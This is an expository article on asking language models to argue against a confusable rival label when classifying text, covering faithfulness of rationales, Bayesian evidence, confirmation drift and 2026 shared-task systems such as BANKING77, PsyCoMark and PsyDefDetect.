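# Asking a language model to argue against confusable labels: effects on classification and on the faithfulness of its reasons

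## What it means to argue against a rival label

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, a topic for a news story, or a type of request for a customer's message. Large language models can do this from written instructions alone, and can also write a rationale, a written justification for the label. A simple prompt requests only reasons in favour of the label. In discrimination-forcing, or discriminative chain-of-thought, the model must also name the label most easily confused with its choice and argue that this other label does not fit. Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, used one version of this method in a system that finds signs of conspiracy thinking in Reddit posts.

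People hope the method will make labels more accurate and make rationales reflect more faithfully how the model chose the label. Either improvement could happen without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### One message, three outputs

Bank support illustrates the method well because its categories are similar. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer queries sorted into 77 intents, and warned that some of the intents partly overlap. Two similar intents are card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate. Judging by their names, the first is for customers whose card has not arrived and the second is for customers who want to know how long a card takes to arrive.

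One message in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, reads "I ordered my card but it still isn't here". Its gold label, the label that the dataset treats as correct, is card_arrival. Here are three outputs that a model might give for it, written for illustration:

| Form | Output |
|---|---|
| Bare label | card_arrival |
| Supporting rationale | The customer has ordered a card and is writing about its delivery. Label: card_arrival |
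| Discriminative rationale | Evidence: "still isn't here". Rival label: card_delivery_estimate. Against the rival: the customer does not ask how long delivery takes, and "still" implies that the expected wait is over. Label: card_arrival |

Many classifiers output only a label, as in the first row. One prompt for these 77 intents, also on Hugging Face, tells the model to return a single category number and no other text. The supporting rationale in the second row argues only for the chosen label, and the same sentence would support card_delivery_estimate about as well if its last word were changed. The discriminative rationale in the third row cannot be reused this way because it depends on a feature of the message that separates the two labels.

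A plain template for the third form looks like this:

```
Message: {text}
Labels: {each label with a one-line definition}

Fill in these fields in order.
Evidence: copy the words of the message that bear on the label.
Rival label: name the most plausible alternative label.
Argument against the rival: explain which words
    of the message tell against it.
Final label: give one label from the list.
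```

The model names the rival in the second field, two fields before it gives the final label, but to do so it must already favor another label. In a close choice between two labels, naming one as the rival is almost the same as rejecting it. The argument can still change the outcome if the model is free to return the rival as its final label, but the template discourages that.

### A fluent reason for almost any label

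The method responds to the complaint that a language model can produce a good-sounding ordinary rationale for nearly any label, including wrong ones. A model generates its account of its own answer as more text rather than reading it from a record of its internal steps, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains in a quiz for non-experts.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) give some idea of how readily models produce reasons for a label. They used natural language inference, where the label records whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 500 sentence pairs, they gave four models every candidate label in turn and asked for explanations, allowing the models to abstain where no reasonable case existed. Three of the models explained an average of 3.00 of the three labels per pair, and the fourth averaged 2.87. Human annotators averaged 1.76, but the comparison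 is somewhat unfair to the models because the annotators explained only labels they had picked themselves. More than one label can also be defensible in this task, but the models still rarely used the permission to abstain.

Zuo and colleagues then had each model score its own explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they supported their labels. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored them one at a time, the average was 0.80. When it was shown all its explanations for the pair together, including those for competing labels, the average fell to 0.50. For Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from Alibaba, the average fell from 0.83 to 0.73. This suggests that a model may rate a reason lower when it also sees the case for a rival label. But a lower score is not necessarily a better one, and showing the explanations together also made the prompt longer, which Zuo and colleagues think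 may have overwhelmed the smaller models.

With real labels the problem can be worse, because the argument for the "wrong" label is sometimes a good one. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, compare two messages that ask how long a card will take to arrive. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the gold label card_arrival, while the other message, about a new card, has card_delivery_estimate. A model could argue for card_delivery_estimate on the first message, quoting "how long" and pointing out that the customer reports nothing overdue, and be marked wrong. Using two automatic checks, Ying and Thomas flagged over 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages, about 14 percent, as possible label errors, though they had not yet confirmed them by hand. In the check for near-identical messages with different labels, card_arrival came out worst. So on the pairs of labels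 where a counter-argument should help most, part of the measured error may come from mistakes in the dataset's labels.

The complaint is about the gap between a rationale's plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. The paper illustrates the gap with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to explain its decisions. The system highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because they could recognize a bad answer by its silly-looking explanation, but the highlights would not reflect how the system decided.

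Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules matter a good deal for discriminative rationales. Human judges should not rate faithfulness, because they cannot see the model's process and instead rate how convincing the text is. Evaluations of faithfulness should not use gold labels either, because the explanation of a wrong decision can also be faithful. So a reader who finds the third row of the table more persuasive than the second shows that it is more plausible, and a model that picks the gold label more often after writing such rows has become more accurate, but neither result shows whether the rationales are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and would fail a strict standard.

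A post-hoc rationale is an explanation that a model writes to fit a label already chosen or supplied. It may happen to give the real reason for the choice, but nothing in the procedure makes that likely.

### Where the label stands in the output

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Whether an argument can influence a label therefore depends first on whether the model writes it before the label. Discussions of rationales often fail to distinguish three arrangements.

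In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning before it gives a label. This order lets the reasoning affect the label but does not guarantee that it will. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes a chain-of-thought prompt for 77 banking intents, in which the model first explains what the customer is trying to do and then gives the exact intent. Because the prompt names no rival label, the model writes a supporting rationale.

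Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how the guarantee fails in a simpler kind of system, where one component selects words from a text and a second component sees only those words and predicts the label. The selector can predict a label itself and then pass along whatever words will produce it, even though selection is supposed to come before the decision. Their example is an imagined film review that mentions Iran and also contains the word "disappointed". A selector that has learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of a bad review could decide on that basis and pass along only "disappointed", which looks like a legitimate reason. They also trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one such system, on a news dataset where chance is 25 percent, it guessed the system's labels 42.4 percent of the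 time. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but it does show that the positions contained information about the label, separate from the meaning of the words.

The opposite arrangement puts the label before the argument. Spanakis and colleagues present their counter-argument step as an alternative to post-hoc rationales, yet their printed output format lists the label ahead of both the reasons for it and the reasons against other labels. An argument written after the label cannot change it, though a later step that checks and revises the output can still use the argument. A label-first order can also be honest. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend a design that is openly label-first. A classifier decides on the full text, a selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same label, and the system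 presents those words as evidence for a decision it has already made. The reader sees words that have been checked to support the label, with no claim that they caused the decision.

In the last arrangement, the model receives the gold label instead of choosing one and writes a justification for it, typically to make training data. The justification is post-hoc by design, and its quality doesn't show whether the model would have picked that label. *EVADE* produced its explanations in a similar way, except that its prompts supplied every candidate label, not just the correct one.

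When a model's outputs are filtered by label, the model still chooses the label itself, though filtering is easy to confuse with supplying the label. *CLSGen* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model writes its own label and explanation for each text, up to a fixed number of times. The first well-formed attempt whose label matches the gold label goes into the training set, and texts with no such attempt are dropped. The filter checks only the label and the format, so a bad argument gets through if its label happens to be correct.

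### Fact and foil

A common view in the study of explanation is that "why P?" nearly always means "why P, rather than Q?". In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil, and Tim Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences brought the idea to researchers who build explainable AI. Jacovi and Goldberg, who use these terms, give the example of Elmo, who drank the water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing. Explaining why he drank water rather than tea takes a different reason, such as that he hates tea.

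Whether a reason is good depends on the foil. This also holds for labels, where the chosen label is the fact and the rival label is the foil. "The message is about a new card" is a good reason to prefer card_arrival to pending_transfer, but not to card_delivery_estimate. A supporting rationale doesn't name the foil, so the model may explain why the chosen label is better than an easily distinguished rival when the reader had a more confusable one in mind.

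In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how well people and models recover an unstated foil. Their opening example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. In the experiment, about 50 people read 15 short scenes, each followed by a why-question, and picked which of three contrasts the questioner meant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 scenes, the older Llama-3.1-70B in 12, and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from guessing. The scenes were everyday ones, such as a person opening a window, and did not involve classification, but the results still give a reason to name the rival label explicitly.

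BANKING77 has 77 intents, so each label has 76 possible foils, and an argument against one of them leaves 75 unaddressed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers could not take in an explanation against every alternative at once, so somebody has to choose the foil, and that this choice is not trivial. For example, Ying and Thomas found the BANKING77 message "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" under lost_or_stolen_card. A careful argument that separates card_arrival from card_delivery_estimate would not address that gold label. Some systems deal with this problem by first shortlisting the few candidate labels worth close comparison.

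This tradition describes what people want from an explanation, so it gives good reason to expect that readers will find discriminative rationales more useful. It is not evidence about whether a model's choice actually depended on the contrast that its rationale describes.

### Contrastive chain-of-thought is a different method

The name is easily confused with that of the method in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which changes the examples in the prompt. Each example contains a question, a correct explanation and a wrong explanation. An automatic procedure makes the wrong explanation by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct one. The model then writes its own reasoning and answer to a new question in the ordinary way, and is not asked to name a rival answer or argue against one.

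Chia and colleagues contrast sound and garbled reasoning about the same question in the model's input, whereas a discriminative rationale contrasts two labels for the same text in its output. The rival label is also supposed to be tempting, unlike a scrambled sum. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, their method raised accuracy from 69.2 to 79.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 40.8 to 56.8 percent on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions. These gains are large, but they come from different tasks and a different intervention, so they are at best weak evidence that arguing against a confusable label improves classification.

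## Why a counter-argument could help, and how it could fail

To choose between two labels, A and B, a classifier has to judge how much more likely A is than B, given the text. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, splits this judgment into parts:

```
odds of A over B, given the text
    = prior odds × likelihood ratio of evidence 1
                 × likelihood ratio of evidence 2 × ...
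```

The prior odds are the number of A messages that arrive for each B message. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance that it appears in an A message divided by the chance that it appears in a B message.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the two bank labels, card_arrival (A) and card_delivery_estimate (B), are equally common, so the prior odds are even. Under each label, 90 percent of messages mention a card in the post. The likelihood ratio for that feature is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. But 60 percent of card_arrival messages mention that the card is overdue, against 10 percent of card_delivery_estimate messages. That ratio is 6, so a message with both features has odds of 6 to 1 in favor of card_arrival, a probability of about 86 percent, and the whole shift comes from the mention that the card is overdue.

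The supporting rationale in the earlier table relied on a feature with a ratio near 1, and a competent argument against card_delivery_estimate can't use such a feature. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, which describes an exercise with intelligence analysts, calls evidence diagnostic when its chance of appearing differs between the hypotheses.

How typical a feature is of a label is a poor guide to its diagnostic value. Crupi (2009) points out that evidence can strongly support a hypothesis even when it is improbable under that hypothesis, provided it is still less probable under the alternative. If 2 percent of card_arrival messages mention a missed delivery and only 0.1 percent of card_delivery_estimate messages do (invented numbers again), this rare mention has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of card_arrival. People seem to overlook this. In a common psychological task, participants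 learn how likely one piece of evidence is under a hypothesis and may request one more number. Most ask about a second piece of evidence instead of how likely the first is under the alternative. Asking the model to argue against the rival label directs it to the comparison that most of these participants skip.

Likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the label is fixed. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) builds explanations from the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, known as the weight of evidence, and conditions each piece of evidence on the pieces before it. A customer who writes "still isn't here" will often add "it's late". Counting both at 6 to 1 would give 36 to 1, or 97 percent, when the second phrase may add almost nothing. A counter-argument that lists three wordings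 of one complaint has the same fault.

The other difficulty is the prior, meaning how common each label is. If delivery-time questions were six times as common as complaints about overdue cards, the word "overdue" would only make the two labels equally likely. The template shown earlier defines each label but gives no counts, so the argument against the rival covers the evidence, while the prior depends on whatever the model learned in training.

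For problems with many labels, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling out groups of labels in stages, as a doctor might first explain why a disease is viral rather than bacterial and then which virus it is. For a text classifier, shortlisting is the first stage and the counter-argument is the last.

All this evidence was in the message before the model wrote anything, and in classical information theory, processing a message cannot add information about its label. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead counts only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use for prediction. Computation can increase this usable information, much as decrypting a file makes its contents usable. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), written reasoning is useful when the direct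 step from question to answer is harder to model than the steps from question to reasoning and from reasoning to answer. A current model can probably label "still isn't here" directly. The condition seems more likely to hold for long texts, or for labels whose definitions differ in some fine point.

### The same comparison inside a classifier

A neural classifier makes a similar comparison in its last layer. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, used this to find out which features of a text decide between two particular labels. Their projection works like this:

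1. The network turns the text into a list of numbers, the vector h.
2. The last layer holds one weight vector for each label. To score a label, the network multiplies its weight vector by h, entry by entry, and adds up the results (the dot product).
3. Subtracting the rival's weight vector from the chosen label's gives the difference u = w_A − w_B. The classifier scores A above B exactly when the dot product u·h is positive.
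4. Projecting h onto u keeps only the part of h that lies along u, which is (u·h / u·u) u. The discarded part adds the same amount to both scores.

For example, let h = (3, 1), where the first number records a card in the post and the second a complaint about lateness. Let w_A = (2, 1) and w_B = (2, −1). The scores are 7 for A and 5 for B. The difference u = w_A − w_B is (0, 2), and projecting h onto it leaves (0, 1), which scores 1 for A and −1 for B. Both scores drop by 6, the contribution of the card in the post, and the gap is still 2. In a standard classifier this gap is the logarithm of the odds of A over B, so the part that the projection removes corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. Real representations rarely have one number per feature.

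Jacovi and colleagues measure how much a feature matters to a model's choice between two labels, A and B, by removing the feature and seeing how much A's share of their combined probability changes. They applied this method to RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that they trained further for each task. As a check, they planted words in the training data, such as "Indeed," before every entailment example and "Though," before the others. The method gave the expected answer about the planted word in 96 to 98 percent of test cases.

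In natural language inference, a feature could matter a great deal against one rival label and hardly at all against another. Models tend to predict entailment when all the content words of the second sentence occur in the first. Removing information about this overlap changed entailment's share by 0.433 when the rival was neutral, but by only 0.006 when it was contradiction. For negation words, which push models toward contradiction, the corresponding changes were 0.195 against entailment and 0.051 against neutral. So "the sentences share their words" would be a relevant reason for this model to reject neutral, but not contradiction.

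The features that separate similar labels aren't always good reasons for choosing between them. In a task of predicting one of 27 professions from a short biography, Jacovi and colleagues removed information about gender. The effect was largest, at 0.804, for paralegal against attorney; the next largest was 0.225, for professor against teacher. In this dataset, 9 percent of the paralegals are men, compared with 62 percent of the attorneys. A faithful rationale for choosing between these two labels would have to mention gender, even though one about legal duties would sound plausible. For a medical student's biography, the model wrongly predicted physician instead of surgeon. The words "top medicine" influenced the prediction most overall, but "patients died" had the most influence on the choice of physician over surgeon. Those words are more specific to that choice, since surgeons study medicine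 too, but they aren't a good reason to call someone a physician.

The projection also shows why a close comparison needs a shortlist first. When Jacovi and colleagues kept only the direction that separates attorney from paralegal, the model's probabilities changed much more (a divergence of 2.195) than when they kept only the direction that separates attorney from DJ (0.528). Presumably the features the model uses to distinguish an attorney from a paralegal differ from those it uses to recognize that the text is about law.

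These experiments show that a classifier's choice between two labels depends on their differences, but they involve no written arguments. If anything, the algebra weakens the case for writing a counter-argument. The last layer cancels shared evidence in every prediction, whether or not anyone requests a contrast, so a rationale can be full of shared evidence that did not affect the choice. A language model that writes its label as text has the same kind of last layer, with a weight vector for each piece of text it can produce. A counter-argument can therefore improve the label only by changing h, for instance by making "still" count for more when the model writes the label.

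Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, give a further reason for modest expectations. They asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that explained why the person had a given medical profession, or why they had that profession rather than a named alternative. People marked 8 words on average without an alternative and 4 with one. In a surgeon's biography, for example, they no longer marked "medical degree" when the alternative was physician. Yet agreement between the two conditions was about as high as agreement within each one. The models' highlights hardly differed with and without an alternative, and on a two-label sentiment task their agreement was 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two labels, evidence for one is also evidence against the other. If so, naming an alternative should add least in two-label tasks.

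### When the argument follows the lean

So far the argument has been a neutral report of the evidence, but the model writes it, and the model may already favor a label. Let x be the text, y the label and r a rationale that the model writes before the label. Then

```
p(y | x) = sum over r of  p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)
```

The probability that the model gives label y is the sum, over every rationale it might write, of the chance of writing that rationale times the chance of giving y after it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) splits chain-of-thought into the same two stages, writing the rationale and choosing the label, and its tests on small open models suggest that a model's existing belief affects both. If the model already leans toward label A, that belief can shape both the evidence it writes for A and its argument against B. When it then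 chooses a label, it can treat a weak argument as a strong one or ignore the argument.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses the same sum to train models on questions with known answers. Its procedure aims to draw rationales from p(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales given the question and the answer, which describes post-hoc rationales mathematically. The worry about discriminative rationales is that a model may in effect condition its rationale on the label without being instructed to, even though the label appears last, much like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example.

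Suppose, for illustration, that a model asked for a bare label would choose A 70 percent of the time. Because of this lean, 90 percent of the arguments it writes favor A, and its label agrees with its argument 95 percent of the time. The chance that it chooses A is then

```
0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86
```

The overdue card also produced 86 percent, but that increase came from a word in the message, and here there is no new evidence.

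*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that this model breaks. A rational reasoner cannot predict which way its own belief will move, so the average of its possible later beliefs must equal its present one. If a reasoner that is 70 percent confident in A can end up at either 95 or 5 percent, the average must still be 70, so about 72 percent of the arguments should favor A, not 90 percent. He and colleagues found that beliefs drifted in the direction of the initial lean in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought settings.

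The drift can look like better classification. If A is the gold label, accuracy on such messages rises from 70 to 86 percent when the experimenter samples one output per message. But taking the model's most likely label without an argument would give 100 percent on the same messages. Where the model gives a wrong label 70 percent probability, accuracy falls from 30 to 14 percent. An experiment that compares sampled labels with and without arguments can therefore show a gain that has nothing to do with the content of the arguments.

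*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) presents an extreme version of this idea. In its mathematical model, the system first draws a hypothesis, which then influences every later word. Confidence grows as consistent text accumulates, but the chance of being right stays what it was at the first draw. The paper presents this as an idealization and acknowledges that real models sometimes switch hypotheses partway. Still, the template for discriminative rationales is closer to this idealization than free reasoning is, since a model that names its rival label has more or less drawn its hypothesis. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a model reasoned and answered repeatedly with its earlier attempts in view. After one round, it gave its own answer a probability close to 1 without becoming more accurate.

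Sampling many arguments and taking a vote does not remove a bias they share. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) defines a "truth margin" as the expected share of votes for the correct answer minus the share for the most popular wrong one. If the votes are independent, adding more makes the correct answer more likely to win when the margin is positive and less likely when it is negative. When errors scatter over many answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes. A confusable rival removes this advantage because it collects nearly all the errors. If A is wrong in the 86 percent example, the margin is 14 − 86 = −72 points, and extra samples make A more likely to win.

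The CIA exercise handled the problem by dividing the work. Analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer stored and updated the running odds. A model that fills in a template does both jobs in one pass, so its estimate of the odds can affect how it reads the evidence. Shen and Yao take a related precaution by having other models solve the question without seeing the candidate answers, because seeing a candidate shifts a solver toward it, whether or not the candidate is correct.

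### Predictions that separate the two accounts

If the argument helps by bringing out diagnostic evidence, accuracy should improve on confusable labels and hardly change on easily distinguished ones. That pattern alone is weak support, because on confusable labels the model favors one label only slightly, so sampling can produce errors and mere drift toward the favored label can raise accuracy. It would be more informative to compare the discriminative rationale, which argues against the closest rival, with the model's most likely bare label, a supporting rationale of the same length, and an argument that rejects an unrelated label. If the argument brings out evidence, the discriminative rationale should beat all three. If it only follows the model's existing preference, the choice of rival should matter little, and most labels that change should change toward the one the model already favored.

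Editing the argument is a more direct test. An experimenter can replace an argument for A with one for B and see whether the label changes. If it does not, the argument had no influence on the label. If it does, the argument influences the label but may still have come from the lean. The model in the 86 percent example would pass this test easily, because its label follows its argument 95 percent of the time. Its fault lies in how it writes arguments, and testing that requires changing the input. If an argument rests on the evidence, deleting "still isn't here" from the message should change it, but adding a hint that one label is correct should not, because the hint adds no information about the message.

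Another prediction concerns when the model's confidence rises. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes a method that cuts a chain of reasoning into steps and estimates the model's confidence in its final answer after each one. Confidence should rise gradually if the reasoning accumulates evidence, but it should be high near the start if the model has already chosen its answer. In the bank example, a model that relied on its written argument would be 50 percent confident after writing that the card is in the post, and would reach 86 percent only after writing that it is overdue. High early confidence doesn't necessarily mean the label is poorly founded, because the model reads the whole message before writing and may already have taken "overdue" into account. In that case the label would be well founded, but the written argument would not have produced it.

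## Working systems from shared tasks in 2026

In a shared task, organizers release a labeled dataset and rank teams by how well their systems predict the withheld labels of a test set. Teams in two 2026 shared tasks submitted systems that make a language model weigh rival labels, but only one of these systems explicitly prompts the model for discriminative rationales.

### Actors and victims in conspiracy stories

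SemEval-2026 Task 10, also called PsyCoMark, uses Reddit comments. In one subtask, systems mark the passages that play a role in a conspiracy story. PsyCoMark's *Task Overview* defines five roles: Actor, Action, Effect, Victim and Evidence. In the other subtask, systems decide whether a comment is conspiracy-related.

Spanakis and colleagues built Dynamic Discriminative Chain-of-Thought for the marking subtask. GPT-5.2 reads a comment and some labeled examples, then fills in four fields for each passage: the exact words, the label, why that label fits, and why other labels do not. They prompt the model to contrast the label with the most plausible alternative but give it no list of confusable pairs, so it picks the alternative itself.

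A second call to the model, the critic, checks the draft for misquoted passages, wrong boundaries, wrong labels and reasons that merely restate the label. A third call, the refiner, corrects these errors, and ordinary code then finds each passage's position in the comment. When the refiner changes a label, it is instructed to rewrite both reasons to match, so those reasons are post-hoc rationales.

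The paper's example is "The public was manipulated by the media". With standard chain-of-thought, the model often labels "the public" as Actor because the phrase is the grammatical subject. Asking the model to explain why "the public" might not be an Actor is supposed to lead the model to label it Victim.

One ablation, a test that removes or swaps a single component, compares the two forms. It measures F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). On 100 development documents, the discriminative form raised F1 for Actor from 26.3 to 29.0 and lowered it for Victim from 23.3 to 22.0. Scores vary by about 1.5 points between runs, so the loss could be noise and the gain isn't much larger. The documents contain only about 136 Actor and 72 Victim passages, and the team had tuned its prompts partly on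 them. These results also fit the example poorly, since correctly moving "the public" from Actor to Victim should improve both scores.

Part of the problem may be that the labels are not mutually exclusive. PsyCoMark allows passages to overlap, and where an Actor passage overlaps a Victim passage in the gold labels, the text they share averages 65 percent of the text they cover together. Spanakis and colleagues suggest that conspiracy stories often cast the same party as both. In such cases, it would be wrong to argue that a group is not an actor because it is a victim.

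Other components contributed more. The whole system scored a macro-F1 (the average of the labels' F1 scores) of 0.24 on the development documents, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.2 with a single plain prompt. Without the critic and refiner it scored 0.173, so those two steps account for more than half of the improvement. Some of their effect could come from contrasting labels, since the critic also checks for that. On the test set the system scored 0.21 and came tenth.

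For the other subtask, Spanakis and colleagues called the model separately for each of four jurors with different roles, such as prosecutor and defense attorney. Each juror gives a verdict and then, several fields later, the strongest argument for the opposite verdict. One more call acts as a judge and weighs the four votes. The system came 24th. The ablations remove whole jurors, so they do not show whether arguing the opposite side helped.

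Several teams did better with systems that gave no written reasons. Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues (2026), in *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, trained RoBERTa-large to score every possible passage directly and came seventh in the marking subtask with 0.2251. Their RoBERTa classifier came 12th in the other subtask. Macko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, trained Qwen3-32B to classify comments and came eighth of 52. Both teams trained their models on the task's data, whereas Spanakis and colleagues used prompting without training, so the ranking compares training with prompting at least as much as it compares labels with and without arguments.

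### Advocates for nine levels of defense

The labels in PsyDefDetect, a shared task at the BioNLP 2026 workshop, are even harder to tell apart. The task is to classify psychological defenses, which are strategies, often automatic, that people use to manage distress, such as denial or humor. Systems are given a conversation between a person seeking emotional support and a supporter, and assign one of nine labels to something the seeker wrote. Levels 1 to 7 run from acting out to mature coping, level 0 means no defense, and level 8 means there is too little information to decide.

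According to *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026), the dataset has 2,336 labeled utterances from 200 conversations, and 51.8 percent of the utterances are level 7. The official ranking uses macro-F1 over levels 1 to 8, so a rare level counts as much as level 7.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at PsyDefDetect*, describe the system that came second of 21 teams, with 0.4055. Their example of a hard case is a seeker who, when asked how they are, replies that they are OK and just have many unknowns to deal with. This looks like someone coping well, which would be level 7. The gold label is level 6, because the seeker acknowledges the difficulty but shows none of the emotion one would expect. Their system works in three stages, all using Google's Gemini 2.5:

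1. Three specialists classify the utterance in parallel. One reasons from clinical theory, one checks behavioral signs of each level, and one compares the utterance with similar labeled examples. Each gives a label, an alternative and a confidence. If all three choose the same label and at least two are highly confident, the system stops here.
2. Otherwise, all their labels and alternatives form a shortlist, to which the system adds at least one rare level. Each label on the shortlist gets an advocate, which looks at examples of that label and rates the evidence for it as strong, moderate or weak.
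3. If only one label has a strong rating, it wins, even if most of the specialists preferred another. If several do, a further call compares two candidates head to head, using examples of both.

The advocates in effect write supporting rationales, since each argues only for its own label. The system compares rival labels only in the head-to-head step, and it fails there. In 96 percent of its errors the correct label was on the shortlist, and in 76 percent it was rated at least moderate. But in 94 percent a wrong label, usually level 7, was rated strong. The level 7 advocate rated its evidence strong 73 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 43 percent for the others. As in *EVADE*, the model could make a good case for too many labels.

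Written rules made the largest difference, raising the system's score from 0.268 to 0.382. The score without rules was only slightly higher than the 0.260 that *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no task-specific training and no council of specialists and advocates. The system without rules was more accurate than Gemini, however, at 65.3 percent against 56.4 percent.

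Some of the rules are discriminative, including tests for eight easily confused pairs of levels and a requirement that the model name a specific mature defense before choosing level 7. Other rules list behavioral signs of single defenses or tell the model to prefer the less mature level when in doubt. That preference changes the prior odds, not the reading of the evidence. Galat and Rizoiu report only the combined effect of the rules, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.114 gain came from comparing rival labels.

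Holding arguments to a stricter standard didn't reliably help. When Galat and Rizoiu made the level 7 advocate stricter, F1 rose by 1.2 points on the training data but fell by 3.6 points on the test set. Four other prompt changes also raised F1 on the training data and lowered it on the test set. Galat and Rizoiu also trained models to write template reasoning before the label, but the models learned to repeat the template. Training on the label alone worked better.

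The last step raised the score from 0.382 to 0.406 by overriding 16 of the 472 test labels. Three separately trained models provided most of the evidence for these changes, and a critic argued against every proposed change before code applied a final check. Nine of the overrides corrected an error, four spoiled a correct label, and three replaced one wrong label with another. A net gain of five correct labels moved the score by 0.024. The final version was the best of nine submissions scored on the test set, so its score is probably slightly inflated.

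### The winner used votes instead of reasons

The winning system, described in *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), scored 0.420 using nine trained voters that output only labels. Three are versions of Ministral-8B, a small open model from Mistral, trained to write the number of one of the nine levels. The other six choose among levels 1 to 8 with a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal representation of the text. Three of these use Ministral and three use Microsoft's Phi-4. The system answers level 0 if at least two of the first three voters choose it. Otherwise, it chooses the level with the most votes, or level 7 if there is a tie.

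Steigerwald and colleagues wanted voters that made different mistakes, so that each could be outvoted where it was wrong. Their ablations support this idea. Five Ministral voters trained in the same way scored 0.373. A team of six scored no higher when all six learned to write the label as text, but reached 0.391 when three of them used the statistical classifier. Adding the three Phi-4 voters raised the score to 0.420, and two other models in their place did nearly as well (0.414 and 0.417). Extra training data also helped, since the nine voters scored 0.378 without the 738 artificial conversations written by GPT-5.2.

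| System | Macro-F1, levels 1–8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no task-specific training (Na and colleagues) | 0.260 |
| UTS specialists and advocates, without clinical rules | 0.268 |
| One trained Ministral-8B (Na and colleagues) | 0.315 |
| Nürnberg, five similar voters | 0.373 |
| UTS specialists and advocates, with clinical rules | 0.382 |
| Nürnberg, six voters trained in two ways | 0.391 |
| UTS, with 16 overrides | 0.406 |
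| Nürnberg, nine voters | 0.420 |

The UTS system shows why voters need to make different mistakes. Galat and Rizoiu ran their specialists and advocates three times with identical settings. On the rare levels, labels that all three runs agreed on were wrong 59 to 80 percent of the time. Repeating the same kind of argument mostly repeated its bias, as the earlier analysis of voting would predict. The Nürnberg voters reduced this problem but still labeled 7 of the 13 level 5 utterances as level 7.

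The leaderboard is good evidence that both complete systems work, at least on new utterances from conversations that also appear in the training data. It is little evidence of which parts of the systems produced the results. The two teams used different models, training data and instructions, so the winner's lead does not show that voting beats argument. The lead over second place is also small, at 0.0145 macro-F1. The test set has only seven level 8 utterances, and a system that uses that label seven times would gain about 0.018, more than the whole lead, by getting one more of them right. An experiment that measures what comparing rival labels contributes has to keep everything else fixed.

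Nor does either leaderboard bear on faithfulness, since it scores only labels.

### Disputed gold labels

Even a perfect argument can raise accuracy only where the gold label follows from the text. For PsyDefDetect, two trained annotators labeled every utterance independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.639. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)
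        / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If both annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the finished dataset, they would agree by chance on about 31 percent of utterances, mostly because both chose level 7 so often. A kappa of 0.639 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 75 percent of utterances.

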